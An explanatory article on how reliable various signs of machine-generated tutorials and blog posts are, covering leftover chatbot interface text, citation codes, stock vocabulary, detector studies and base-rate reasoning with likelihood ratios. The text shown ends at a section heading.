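# Signs that a tutorial or blog post was machine-generated, and how reliable they are

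## What "machine-generated" means and how to measure a sign

Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone has been able to produce a programming tutorial or technical blog post by typing a request. A chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), software that learned from large amounts of text and writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Authors seldom say they used one. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) checked 200 newspaper articles that detection software had flagged and found that 96.5% of the authors had not disclosed any use of AI. Readers therefore rely on signs, which are features of a text that they take as evidence that a machine wrote it. The invented excerpt below contains four common ones.

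> In today's fast-paced digital landscape, working with CSV files is an essential skill.
>
> To read the file, we use Python's `csv` module.
>
> To tidy the rows, we use a small helper.
>
> To show the totals, we use a loop.
>
> Copy code
>
> ```python
> import csv
>
> with open("sales.csv") as f:
>     rows = list(csv.DictReader(f))
>
> for row in clean_rows(rows):
>     print(row["total"])
> ```

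"Copy code" is a button label that somebody pasted into the article by accident. It shows that the code block came from a page with such a button, but not who wrote the sentences around it. Three paragraphs open with the same construction, which could come from a language model or from an author filling in a template. Marketing writers used phrases like the one about the digital landscape long before chatbots existed. The function `clean_rows` is never defined. A model may have made it up, or the author may have taken the snippet from a larger project without including the function.

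Each of the four signs has an innocent explanation, and how much weight a sign deserves depends on how often that explanation is true.

### Where a model's habits come from

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or part of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It learns these probabilities from its training text. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* that some kinds of writing are overrepresented in that text, so a model can use certain words and constructions more than people typically do. Their example is the em dash, which is common in journalism and academic prose.

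A later stage of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, adds to this. People judge a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model toward the ones those people prefer. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) suggest in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* that this stage may make models very good at writing clear and appealing posts. It plausibly also teaches them a few safe ways to structure an answer, which they use whether or not the subject calls for them.

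A model learned its habits from people, or from what people liked, so nearly every one also appears in some people's own writing. The difference is how often the habits appear. Bestvater and colleagues therefore warn that em dashes or serial commas alone do not necessarily mean that a text came from AI.

### Four cases of authorship

Writing a tutorial involves deciding what to say and then finding the words, and a model can do either. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a document's ideas (what its author decided to say, including how it is organized) from its prose (the wording). Most tutorials fall into one of four cases.

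- Fully generated: someone asks a chatbot for a tutorial on CSV files and publishes the answer.
- Machine-worded from human ideas: an engineer solves a problem, hands rough notes to a model and publishes the article that it writes.
- Machine-edited: the engineer writes the article and has a model correct the grammar or smooth the sentences.
- Fully human: the engineer writes the article without a model.

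A text is machine-generated if a language model produced most of its wording, whoever supplied the ideas. That takes in the fully generated tutorial and the one written up from notes. (Desai and colleagues also consider a person who writes up a model's ideas in their own words. Signs in the wording are no help there.)

The question "was it AI?" has a clear answer for an article that is fully generated or fully human. For the other two cases, the answer depends on how much AI involvement counts, and researchers set different limits. In the test collections that Desai and colleagues used, a human text counts as AI prose once a model has edited it, however lightly. In the mildest version of one collection, the model changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram, a commercial detector (software that estimates whether a text was machine-generated), calls a text AI-assisted only when the editing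 passes a threshold. Because the two definitions give the same document different labels, Desai and colleagues did not score Pangram on those documents. Wu and colleagues used no cutoff and instead gave each post a score between 0 and 1 for the extent of AI writing or editing.

Two detectors can disagree widely on text written partly by a model. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested 258 essays and scientific texts that people had written with a model, which had supplied a median of 77% of the text. Open Pangram, a freely available detector related to the commercial Pangram, flagged 94.2% of them. Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models, flagged 34.1%. Some of the gap is error, and some arises because the two programs measure different things.

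The code and the explanation in a tutorial can have different authors, so a stray button label is evidence about the code and a stock phrase is evidence about the prose. Neither shows whether anybody ran the program before publishing it, which is often what the reader wants to know.

### Error rates, base rates and the likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader treats a sign as a test and calls every post that contains it machine-generated. The true positive rate is the share of machine-generated posts that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of human-written posts that it flags. Each flagged human-written post is a false positive, and each machine-generated post that the test misses is a false negative. Both rates describe posts whose origin is already known. To estimate how likely a flagged post of unknown origin is to be machine-generated, the reader also needs the base rate,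 which is the share of machine-generated posts among all the posts being judged.

Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, shows how much the base rate matters using an imaginary detector that catches 95% of AI-generated essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If 1% of 10,000 essays are AI-generated, the detector correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 495, so a flagged essay has only about a 16% chance of being AI-generated. If half of the essays are AI-generated, that chance rises to 95%.

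The likelihood ratio condenses the two error rates into one number. It is how many times more common a sign is in machine-generated texts than in human-written ones, or the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. It enters the calculation through odds. A base rate of 10% means one machine-generated post for every nine human ones, or odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' theorem then takes a simple form:

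posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the reader notices the sign, and the posterior odds are the odds afterward. Take an invented sign that occurs in 30% of machine-generated posts and 3% of human-written ones. Its likelihood ratio is 10. At a base rate of 10% the odds go from 1:9 to 10:9, a probability of about 53%. At a base rate of 50% they go from 1:1 to 10:1, or about 91%. Counting posts gives the same result:

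| Base rate | Machine posts with the sign, per 10,000 posts | Human posts with the sign, per 10,000 posts | Chance that a post with the sign is machine-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 150 | 285 | 34% |
| 10% | 300 | 270 | 53% |
| 30% | 900 | 210 | 81% |
| 50% | 1,500 | 150 | 91% |

The absence of this sign is much weaker evidence than its presence. The sign is missing from 70% of machine posts and 97% of human ones, a ratio of about 0.72. If half of all posts are machine-generated, a post without the sign still has a 42% chance of being one of them.

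A sign can also be both rare and strong. If a stray button label appeared in one machine-generated post in 200 and one human post in 20,000 (again invented figures), its ratio would be 100, although it would be absent from 99.5% of machine-generated posts. Some doubt would still remain because, as Schnell points out, the probability that a post is machine-generated reaches 100% only if no human could have produced the text.

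A likelihood ratio measured on one set of texts may not hold for another. Schnell argues that no single distribution of human writing exists, because it varies with genre, subject, native language and editorial convention, and that machine writing varies with the model, the prompt and later revision. A ratio from student essays may therefore be badly off for tutorials, where human authors also write in numbered steps and standard phrases. The ratio and the base rate must also use the same definition of "machine-generated". If the ratio was measured on fully generated posts but the base rate includes machine-edited ones, the two numbers come from different populations.

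### Signs that occur together

Multiplying the ratios of the four signs in the opening excerpt is correct only if the signs are independent within each group. A human-written post that shows the first sign must be no more likely than other human-written posts to show the second, and the same must hold among machine-generated posts. Signs with a common cause do not meet this condition.

Suppose a fixed opening sentence and a closing list of takeaways each occur in 30% of machine-generated posts and 3% of human ones, a ratio of 10 for each feature. If the features occur independently within each group, the ratios multiply to 100, and at a base rate of 10%, a post with both has a 92% probability of being machine-generated. Now suppose all the human posts with these features come from one company whose house style requires both. Then 3% of human posts have the pair, rather than the 0.09% expected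 under independence. If the features are still independent in machine-generated posts, 9% of those have the pair, so the ratio is only 3 and the probability is 25%. This is lower than the 53% from checking for only one feature, because a post with both is more likely to come from the company. If the features also always occurred together in machine-generated posts, the ratio would stay at 10 and the second feature would add no information.

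The safe method is to divide the share of machine-generated posts that show all of the signs by the share of human posts that do. Visokay and colleagues checked whether their detectors' false alarms overlapped before combining them. On 1.77 million English-language pages from before 2022, where they treated every flag as a false alarm, Open Pangram and Binoculars both flagged 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their false alarms were independent. A third detector, Pangram 4, comes from the same company as Open Pangram and tended to miss the same machine-written texts. The researchers left it out of their estimate because including it would have counted the same evidence twice. Open Pangram's false alarms also clustered within websites, which suggests that it was reacting to site templates, much as a reader might react to a house style.

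Agreement between independent signs is good evidence that a text was machine-generated. Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, ran Binoculars and the commercial detector GPTZero on 2,909 English Wikipedia articles from August 2024. GPTZero flagged 156 and Binoculars flagged 96. Both flagged the same 45 articles, compared with about five expected by chance. Among 2,965 articles from before March 2022, the detectors flagged 39 and 31, with none in common.

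### How common machine-generated articles are

Recent estimates of the base rate for new English-language web articles range from about a third to a half. The highest comes from *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, which the marketing agency Graphite published in May 2026. Graphite randomly sampled 55,400 English-language articles published from January 2020 to March 2026 from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. It ran each article through Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks and averaged the three results. Primarily AI-generated articles made up 35.9% of new articles a year after ChatGPT's release and 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026, though the share had barely changed since early 2025.

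Such a figure inherits the errors of its detectors. A standard correction is:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Graphite's three detectors flagged between 1.4% and 1.8% of the articles from before ChatGPT and missed, on average, about 1% of the test articles written entirely by models. Correcting for those error rates changes the measured share from 49.9% to 49.6%. But Graphite did not test model drafts that a person had reworked. If such drafts raised the share of missed articles to 30%, the same 49.9% would imply a true share of about 71%.

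Estimates also depend on the choice of detector and how mixed authorship is counted. Graphite's first study, in October 2025, used a single detector, and its estimates were 3.3 percentage points higher on average. That detector had a false positive rate of about 4.2%, according to TechRadar's *The internet is now mostly written by machines, study finds*. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) cautioned that many articles are no longer purely human or purely AI. Graphite counts GPTZero's "mixed" verdict, which 6.4% of the articles received, as AI.

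Other samples of new pages give lower figures. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled English-language pages from the Internet Archive and ran Pangram on the longest paragraph of each. By mid-2025, it classified roughly 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted. Bestvater and colleagues also found 35% among pages in a July 2026 sample that were published after ChatGPT's release. However, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a machine-readable date, and those pages are not a random subset of the web, according to the methodology notes for Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*

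Estimates for all existing pages, old and new, differ more sharply. Bestvater and colleagues put the share at 10% of English-language pages in July 2026, while Visokay and colleagues put it at 32.8% of English-only pages a month later, and at about 24% across all languages. Both teams sampled Common Crawl and used Open Pangram. Bestvater and colleagues chose a cut-off at which the detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, and reported the flagged share without adjusting it. Visokay and colleagues used a cut-off that flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, added a second detector, Binoculars, and estimated how many flags were wrong and how many machine-written pages both detectors had missed. They also excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. These choices probably explain much of the gap.

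The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* reported results from Pangram's AI detector for April to June 2026. On Medium, where many programmers publish tutorials, the detector classified 28% of posts of 50 to 250 words and 31% of longer ones as fully AI-generated. On Substack, the shares were 12% and 10%. The sample was not random. According to 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*, it came from users of Pangram's browser extension who agreed to share results for the posts they came across, about a million on five platforms. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, regards the figures as a lower bound because people who install such an extension probably avoid AI-written posts. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites an older estimate of roughly 40% for Medium and Quora, but that estimate used a different detector and sample, so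 the lower 2026 figures for Medium are not evidence of a decline.

None of these studies isolates programming tutorials, so a reader has to use the base rate from the most similar population. The type of site can guide that choice, since Visokay and colleagues estimated 29.5% for pages on .com domains and 6.1% for .edu. For a Medium post from 2026, a base rate of about 30% is reasonable, and the invented sign with a ratio of 10 would raise the probability to 81%. The date can matter more than anything in the text. If there is reliable evidence that a post dates from before November 2022, the base rate is close to zero, and the same sign most likely reflects the author's own habits.

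## Text left behind by the chat window or coding tool

Copied interface text is words or codes from a chat window, website or coding tool that an author pasted into an article by accident. The "Copy code" line in the opening excerpt is an example. People rarely type such text on purpose, so it is stronger evidence of machine generation than a stock phrase. It can still mislead, because some of it comes from websites unrelated to language models.

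### Button labels

Text copied from a web page by dragging the mouse across it can include button labels. In an older layout of ChatGPT, a bar above each code block showed the programming language on the left and a "Copy code" button on the right. Pasting removes the gap between them, so a Python example begins with "pythonCopy code". When OpenAI later put separate Copy and Edit buttons in the bar, the result became "pythonCopyEdit".

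The copy button copies only the code, so a fused label comes from an author who selected the answer by dragging. The bar with the label sits above the code, so the selection probably began in the explanation before it. The label is therefore also some evidence that the prose was copied from the chat.

Some articles contain the phrase "Regenerate response", the label of a button in early versions of ChatGPT that made the chatbot try again. Glynn (2024), in *Suspected Undeclared Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Academic Literature*, found it in 58 papers whose authors had apparently copied it along with the answer. In one paper, the phrase appeared in the reference list. This prompted a check of the whole list, which found that 18 of the 76 references appeared not to exist.

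### Citation codes and tagged links

Chatbots that search the web cite sources in their answers, and the citations often break when someone pastes the answer elsewhere. Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing lists such traces, along with many weaker signs. Volunteer editors from WikiProject AI Cleanup, who look for undisclosed machine-generated text, maintain the guide, and its examples come from Wikipedia. The guide is advice, not policy, and the wider community of editors has not reviewed it.

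When ChatGPT cites a web page, its underlying answer contains a placeholder such as `turn0search0`, which the chat window displays as a link. A person who copies the answer may get the placeholder instead, often with "cite" in front and special characters on either side. The number after "search" rises as the answer goes on, so a pasted article can contain a series of these codes. Wikipedia editors first saw them in February 2025. A June 2026 copy of Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing lists several similar codes, and the current version adds the highlighting from Gemini.

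| Leftover text | Likely tool | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| `turn0search0`, `turn0news0` | ChatGPT | A link to a web source |
| `turn0image0` | ChatGPT | An image in the answer |
| `contentReference[oaicite:0]`, `oai_citation` | ChatGPT | A link to a source, lost through a bug |
| A site's name with a number, as in "Wikipedia+1" | ChatGPT | Links to sources |
| `attributableIndex` | ChatGPT | Attribution data for a sentence |
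| `[web:1]`, `[attached_file:1]` | Possibly Perplexity | A source or an uploaded file |
| `grok-card` | Grok | A citation |
| `<mark>` tags around ordinary sentences | Gemini | Highlighting from a fact-checking feature |

No typing habit or house style leads to `oaicite`, and the guide's editors count exposed citation data as an unambiguous indicator. The `<mark>` tag is weaker evidence because it is a standard web tag that people also use to highlight text.

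Stray Markdown symbols are an even weaker sign. Chatbots format their answers in Markdown, a plain-text notation for headings, lists and code blocks. The symbols stand out on Wikipedia, which uses a different notation, but they mean very little on a programming blog. Many developers and technical writers use Markdown every day, as the guide's editors acknowledge, so a stray asterisk may only mean that a page failed to display properly.

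Links copied from a chatbot may include a tag, often a UTM parameter, that records where a visitor came from. ChatGPT may add `utm_source=chatgpt.com` or `utm_source=openai`, Microsoft Copilot may add `utm_source=copilot.com`, and Grok uses `referrer=grok.com`. Gemini and Claude use such tags less often. According to Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing, a ChatGPT tag is strong evidence, though not quite proof, that ChatGPT was involved, but it does not prove that ChatGPT wrote the text. Some editors ask a chatbot to find sources for sentences that already exist. Wikipedia's edit history shows which happened, but most blogs have no public edit history. A writer may also have copied the link, tag included, from another page.

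### Indentation copied from a terminal

In *New AI slop signal*, the software developer Xe Iaso describes a leftover made only of spaces. It comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, which runs in a terminal (a text-only window for typing commands). When a user asks for the commands that update an Ubuntu Linux system, Claude Code displays something like this:

```text
● sudo apt update
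  sudo apt upgrade
  sudo apt autoremove
```

A blog post may then contain this:

```text
sudo apt update
  sudo apt upgrade
  sudo apt autoremove
```

The spaces survive because of four small steps.

1. Claude Code puts a bullet and a space before the first command and two spaces before every later one, so that the commands line up on the screen.
2. The author starts selecting at the first letter of the first command, which leaves out the bullet and its space.
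3. The selection runs to the end of the last command and takes in the whole of every later line, including the two spaces at its start.
4. The author pastes the text into a code block. The editor keeps the spaces, because indentation is part of the syntax in some languages.

These commands still work because a Linux shell ignores spaces at the start of a line, so an author could test them and never notice the problem. But if the first line of a Python script is a simple statement and the second has two extra spaces, Python stops with an indentation error. The same pattern in a Python example therefore suggests that nobody ran the code as published.

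Iaso reads the pattern as a sign that the post is "AI slop", or at least that somebody blindly pasted commands from Claude Code. The mechanism supports only the second reading, and copying any indented block from its first visible letter gives the same result. Programmers often copy from indented blocks, for instance in a configuration file or inside a function. A bulleted list in Markdown source can have exactly the same shape as Claude Code's display. Iaso gives one example and no count, so the likelihood ratio of this sign is unknown.

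### Chatbot replies and unfilled placeholders

A chatbot often surrounds the text a user wants with conversation, such as agreeing to the request at the start or offering more help at the end. An author who copies the whole answer publishes the conversation too. Glynn cites a since-retracted paper on lithium batteries whose introduction opened with "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic". Chatbots also warn that their training data stops at a certain date, using phrases such as "As of my last knowledge update".

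Newer tools leave similar traces. Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing lists a draft from April 2026 that still contained an instruction to delete a section before submission, and an edit summary from June 2026 that began with "Claude responded:". Another draft, from May 2026, had a list of submission notes in HTML comments, which browsers do not display. A reader might find similar comments in the source of a tutorial page.

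Some of these phrases are much weaker evidence in a blog post. "I hope this helps" and "let me know" look wrong in an encyclopedia article, which does not address the reader, but bloggers ended tutorials that way long before ChatGPT. The pronouns "I" and "you" are also weaker evidence. The first-person singular appeared in 55.2% of the excerpts that Glynn collected, and 13.8% addressed the reader directly. Both are normal in a tutorial, though odd in a research paper with several authors. A phrase is still good evidence in a blog post if it makes sense only as a reply to the author, such as an introduction "for your topic".

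A chatbot may leave a placeholder for the user to fill in, such as "[Your Name]", and some users forget to. Wikipedia editors have found citations with `INSERT_SOURCE_URL_30` for the address and `2025-XX-XX` for the date. But people also write templates with placeholders, and some of Wikipedia's own templates insert standard comments that resemble a chatbot's. Wikipedia's "Signs of AI writing" therefore advises checking the template before citing such a comment as a sign.

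Programming tutorials normally use placeholders such as `YOUR_API_KEY` to mark values that each reader must supply. A placeholder is suspicious only where the author should have filled it in, as in a byline or a source link, and even there a human author may have forgotten to finish a draft.

### Why only a few signs justify speedy deletion

Wikipedia's editors normally discuss a proposed deletion for seven days. In August 2025 the English-language edition adopted a faster procedure, now called criterion G15, for unambiguously machine-generated pages. An administrator can delete such a page without the discussion, as 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* reported. Because fewer people can catch a mistake, the criterion covers only the most objective signs, which do not depend on a reader's sense of style.

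One sign is leftover text that a chatbot addressed to its user, such as "Certainly, here is". heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy* reports the rule's drafters' reasoning that a leftover reply indicates the submitter has not even proofread the text. This holds whether the chatbot wrote the whole page or a single paragraph. A tutorial author who missed such a phrase may not have checked the commands either.

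Most of the guide covers typical words and formatting, which are not enough on their own for speedy deletion, according to *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content*. A high detector score is not enough either. The Decoder's *Here’s how to spot AI writing, according to Wikipedia editors* reports that the guide recommends looking for a combination of these weaker signs before reaching a verdict.

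### Leftovers with another origin

DEV Community, a blogging site for programmers, gives each code block a full-screen button with the hidden labels "Enter fullscreen mode" and "Exit fullscreen mode". These labels are included in the text when somebody copies the article or a program scrapes it. An article on another site with these phrases after every code block almost certainly came from DEV. Somebody may have taken it without permission, or the author may have republished it. The labels can't be used to tell whether a person or a machine wrote the original, because DEV adds them to both kinds of post.

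Documentation sites and code hosts also commonly have copy buttons, so the word "Copy" alone is no evidence of a chatbot. "Copy code" is more specific, though other sites can use that label too. "pythonCopy code" is stronger evidence still, because it would have to come from a site that puts the language name directly before that exact label.

Code copied from an ordinary website can also contain invisible traces, such as non-breaking spaces, which look like normal spaces but which Python does not accept as indentation. They show that someone copied the code, but not whether it came from a chat window.

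From 2018 to 2023, a flaw in Wikipedia's visual editor led many people to insert references to unrelated medical papers by accident. In 2020, for example, a list of Disney television films ended up citing a paper about rat livers. Such references look like ones a chatbot invented, but they generally aren't.

Articles about chatbots quote these phrases deliberately. A web-scraping post from SIUE, a university in Illinois, reproduces a conversation with ChatGPT under the headings "Prompt" and "ChatGPT", including a reply that begins with "Great!". A search for chatbot phrases could flag this post and be right that ChatGPT wrote those passages, but the post already labels them as ChatGPT's.

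Even a genuine leftover may apply to only part of an article. A "Copy code" label may belong to a single regular expression in a tutorial that an engineer otherwise wrote by hand. According to a correction that Glynn quotes, ChatGPT was used to edit the English of newly added passages in a paper containing "regenerate response". The rest of the paper may not have involved a model at all. The position of leftovers helps show how much of an article they apply to, since citation codes at the end of every paragraph apply to far more of it than one label above one snippet.

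### How often leftovers occur

Most available counts of leftover text come from academic publishing. They include only papers found by searching for a particular phrase, so they cannot show what share of machine-generated papers contain leftover text.

404 Media searched Google Scholar for "As of my last knowledge update" and got 115 results. The months and years in the papers matched ChatGPT's actual updates, which is good evidence that the phrase came from the chatbot. But 115 is the raw number of search results, so it would include any paper that quotes the phrase to discuss it. Retraction Watch, a website that tracks withdrawn research, keeps a list of papers with pasted ChatGPT text. The list held nearly 100 articles when the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP wrote about it.

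Glynn searched Google Scholar for several typical phrases, added cases from Retraction Watch, then examined each result by hand and rejected those where the context justified the wording. The first 500 documents to pass were 449 journal articles and 51 conference papers. Of these, 49.0% mentioned a knowledge cutoff, 31.8% contained "Certainly, here", 11.6% contained "Regenerate response", and 8.6% contained a statement that the writer was a language model. Because Glynn chose the papers for containing such phrases, the percentages do not show how common any phrase is in machine-generated papers generally.

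Glynn does not report the number of rejected hits, so the share of innocent ones is unknown. Some innocent hits may also remain in the collection. About 34 of the 500 papers (6.8%) are dated before 2022 and are false positives if those dates are genuine. Because a dishonest publisher can falsify a date, Glynn excluded a paper for its early date only if a reputable index confirmed it. Outside confirmation is also scarce, since journals formally corrected or retracted only 11 of the papers, and four of those notices named ChatGPT.

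Even so, 500 is tiny compared with the millions of papers researchers publish every year. Glynn thinks the collection is probably a small fraction of the undeclared AI text in the literature, since light proofreading is enough to remove the phrases. Software can also remove them. In September 2026, English Wikipedia switched on a tool that warns editors when they paste text containing metadata from a major chatbot.

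There appears to be no published count of such leftovers in tutorials or technical blogs. The nearest figure concerns pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) found explicit evidence of AI authorship in 334 (5.0%) of the 6,618 pull requests labeled as human in its dataset. The evidence included "Generated with" lines, co-author lines naming an AI tool, and links to sessions with a coding agent. Developers often run such agents on their own machines and submit the results from their own accounts, so their pull requests can be mislabeled as human.

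People often use generic "Co-authored-by" and "Signed-off-by" lines, which appear in 14.7% of these pull requests. Counting them would have roughly tripled the estimate, and about two in three flagged pull requests would have had no AI-specific marker. Tool names can also mislead, because "cursor" is a common database term as well as the name of a coding agent.

The 5.0% is a minimum. Ghaleb also trained a classifier on text with every explicit marker removed, then scored the same pull requests with it. Of those scoring above 0.9 for AI authorship, 39.1% contained an explicit marker. Ghaleb then read the 40 with the highest scores. Fourteen disclosed AI use, another 16 had the structured template and commit style typical of coding agents, and 10 were inconclusive.

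These figures apply only partly to tutorials. Coding agents add many of their markers automatically, while "Copy code" appears in a blog post only if the author leaves it there by mistake. The tool's name appears in 98% of the pull requests that the dataset attributes to GitHub Copilot and 83% of those it attributes to OpenAI Codex. Nothing suggests that leftover text is nearly as common in tutorials. A tutorial's companion repository may be a better place to look because its commit history can contain the same co-author lines, though these are evidence about the code, not the article.

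A post without leftover text is therefore hardly any evidence of a human author. If one machine-generated post in 200 contained a leftover, as in the earlier invented example, a reader who began with a 30% probability that a post was machine-generated and found no leftover would lower that probability only to 29.9%.

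## Stock words, sentence patterns and dashes

Most machine-generated posts probably contain no leftover chatbot text, so readers usually have to judge the wording. They point to words that chatbots favor, such as "delve", "crucial" and "testament", and to a handful of sentence patterns.

| Sign | Invented example from a tutorial | Where else it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Favored word | "Error handling is crucial." | Ordinary emphasis |
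| Inflated significance | "The `csv` module stands as a testament to Python's versatility." | Press releases and marketing copy |
| "Not just X, but Y" | "Caching is not just an optimization, but a mindset." | Speeches, advertising, or correcting a real misunderstanding |
| Group of three | "The result is fast, simple and reliable." | An old rhetorical habit, common on product pages |
| "No X, no Y" chain | "No servers, no configuration, no hassle." | Advertising, or a plain list of what the reader can skip |
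| Tutorial phrase | "Let's dive in!" | Bloggers and video presenters |

Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing has long lists of stock phrases, including "pivotal role", "evolving landscape" and "setting the stage for" under inflated significance, and "boasts a", "vibrant", "groundbreaking" and "diverse array" under promotional language. It quotes a 2024 edit that describes the founding of Catalonia's statistical institute as "marking a pivotal moment in the evolution of regional statistics in Spain". The phrase would suit almost any statistical office if the place name were changed. According to the guide, this happens because models tend to replace a specific, and therefore rare, fact with a generic, positive statement that fits many subjects.

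That suggests it is better to check whether a sentence would fit in any tutorial than to look for the word itself. "Error handling is crucial for robust applications" would, whereas a warning that Python on Windows may write a blank line between CSV rows unless the code sets `newline=""` fits only in a tutorial that covers writing CSV files in Python. But many people also write generic sentences, particularly in introductions.

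The lists also go out of date. According to the guide, older models such as GPT-4 were more blatantly positive than newer ones, which tend to avoid obvious superlatives. By October 2026, the most common signs in new machine-generated text on Wikipedia included vague descriptions of relationships, such as saying a person is "associated with" a company instead of naming their job.

Sentence patterns are harder to count than single words. A ChatGPT answer pictured in the guide describes a car as "not just a meme" but a celebration of car culture. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports that models use more negations than people in scientific text. This is consistent with the "not just X" pattern, but a count of negations also includes ordinary ones such as "does not".

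### How researchers measured the favored words

"Delve" became the best-known example in 2024. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Have Thoroughly Infiltrated Scientific Publishing* counted 349 uses in PubMed, a catalog of biomedical research, for 2020 and 2,847 for 2023. The increase alone doesn't identify the cause, because new subjects and fashions can also make words more common.

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, borrowed a method from studies of excess deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic. They took 15.1 million PubMed abstracts from 2010 to 2024 and found the share that contained each word in each year. From the shares in 2021 and 2022, they projected how common the word would have been in 2024 without chatbots:

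q = p₂₀₂₂ + 2 × max(p₂₀₂₂ − p₂₀₂₁, 0)

Here q is the expected share for 2024. The formula continues any growth between 2021 and 2022 for two more years, and treats a falling word as if it had stayed level. The researchers then compared q with p, the share they observed in 2024, in two ways:

- the frequency gap, δ = p − q
- the frequency ratio, r = p ÷ q

Dividing a word's observed frequency by its expected frequency highlights rare words, such as "delves" (28 times as common as expected), "underscores" (13.8 times) and "showcasing" (10.7 times). Subtracting the expected frequency instead highlights common words, such as "potential" (5.2 percentage points above the expected share) and "crucial" (3.7 points).

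The gap between how many abstracts contain a word and how many were expected to also gives a minimum for the use of models. If the share of abstracts containing "potential" is 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, and models caused the increase, then at least 5.2% of abstracts were processed with a model. Combining words raises that minimum. A set of 291 rarer style words gave 13.6% and a separate set of ten common ones gave 13.4%, so Kobak and colleagues estimate that at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts were processed with a model.

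The kinds of words that became more common support their explanation. In the pandemic years, the excess words were almost all tied to a subject, such as "remdesivir". In 2024 they were almost all style words, and two-thirds of those 379 words were verbs. A new research topic would not explain why scientists in every field used "underscore" more often. However, the method cannot distinguish text written by a model from text written by people who have picked up a chatbot's vocabulary.

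Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, extended the method to 2025 and to the full text of 1.19 million papers. They also tightened the minimum. Some of the abstracts that a model worked on would have contained the word anyway, and the simple gap misses those. In the notation above, the new bound is:

share of texts involving a model ≥ (p − q) ÷ (1 − q)

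In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, against an expected 33%. That 17-point gap gives a tighter lower bound of 25% (0.17 ÷ 0.67) on the share of abstracts with a model's involvement. Using large sets of words, the researchers estimated that 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers from that month showed signs of such involvement. Those papers were not necessarily machine-generated, because a single edited passage is enough for a paper to count. The expected word frequencies are projections that become less certain with every year after 2022.

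In their comparison of random 255-word passages from December 2025, the estimate was 68% for Discussion sections but only 32% for Methods sections, which, like tutorials, describe a procedure step by step. Scientists may use models less for that kind of writing, or it may leave less room for stock words even when a model produces it. If the second explanation is right, checking for stock words will also miss many machine-generated tutorials.

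### Why a huge increase can say little about one post

Kobak and colleagues state that their method cannot identify individual abstracts, and the figures for "these" show why. If 68% of abstracts involved a model and the word appears in 33% of the rest, it must appear in about 58% of the model-assisted ones to bring its overall share to 50%. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 58 ÷ 33, or about 1.8. An abstract containing "these" then has a 79% chance of involving a model, compared with 68% for an abstract picked at random. If 30% of blog posts involved a model, the same ratio would give a post containing the word only a 43% chance. A word's frequency can therefore reveal hundreds of thousands of machine-assisted papers even when the word is almost useless for judging any one of them.

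"Delves", by contrast, can be strong evidence, but it is rare even in machine-generated text, and its strength as evidence depends on the model and the genre. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, measured how often it appears per million words. The last column below converts their rates to 250-word texts, assuming no text uses the word twice.

| Text | "Delves" per million words | Roughly one text in |
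|---|---|---|
| PubMed abstracts, 2020 | 0.21 | 19,000 |
| PubMed abstracts, 2024 | 14.38 | 280 |
| Preprint abstracts, mostly in physics, mathematics and computing, all years | 3.20 | 1,250 |
| News text and transcripts | 0.79 | 5,100 |
| Abstracts written by GPT-3.5 | 183.17 | 22 |
| Abstracts written by GPT-4o mini | 23.01 | 170 |

Between 2020 and 2024, "delves" became 68 times as common in PubMed abstracts, but still only about one in 280 contained it. Its likelihood ratio is about 870 when GPT-3.5 is compared with the PubMed abstracts of 2020, and about 7 when GPT-4o mini is compared with the preprint abstracts. If 30% of texts were machine-generated, a text containing "delves" would be 99.7% likely to be machine-generated using the first ratio and about 75% likely using the second. Neither comparison involves tutorials, so a reader of a programming blog doesn't know which figure is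 closer to the truth for that blog.

A word that looks odd in a medical abstract may be normal in a product announcement. "Boasts" is on Wikipedia's list, and its use in PubMed rose tenfold between 2020 and 2024. Yet the news text contained it 14 times per million words, while GPT-4o mini used it less than once per million in its abstracts.

A word counter that ignores meaning would also wrongly flag some programming tutorials. "Underscore" is the name of a character common in Python code, and Delve is a debugger for the Go language.

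### Grammar that readers rarely notice

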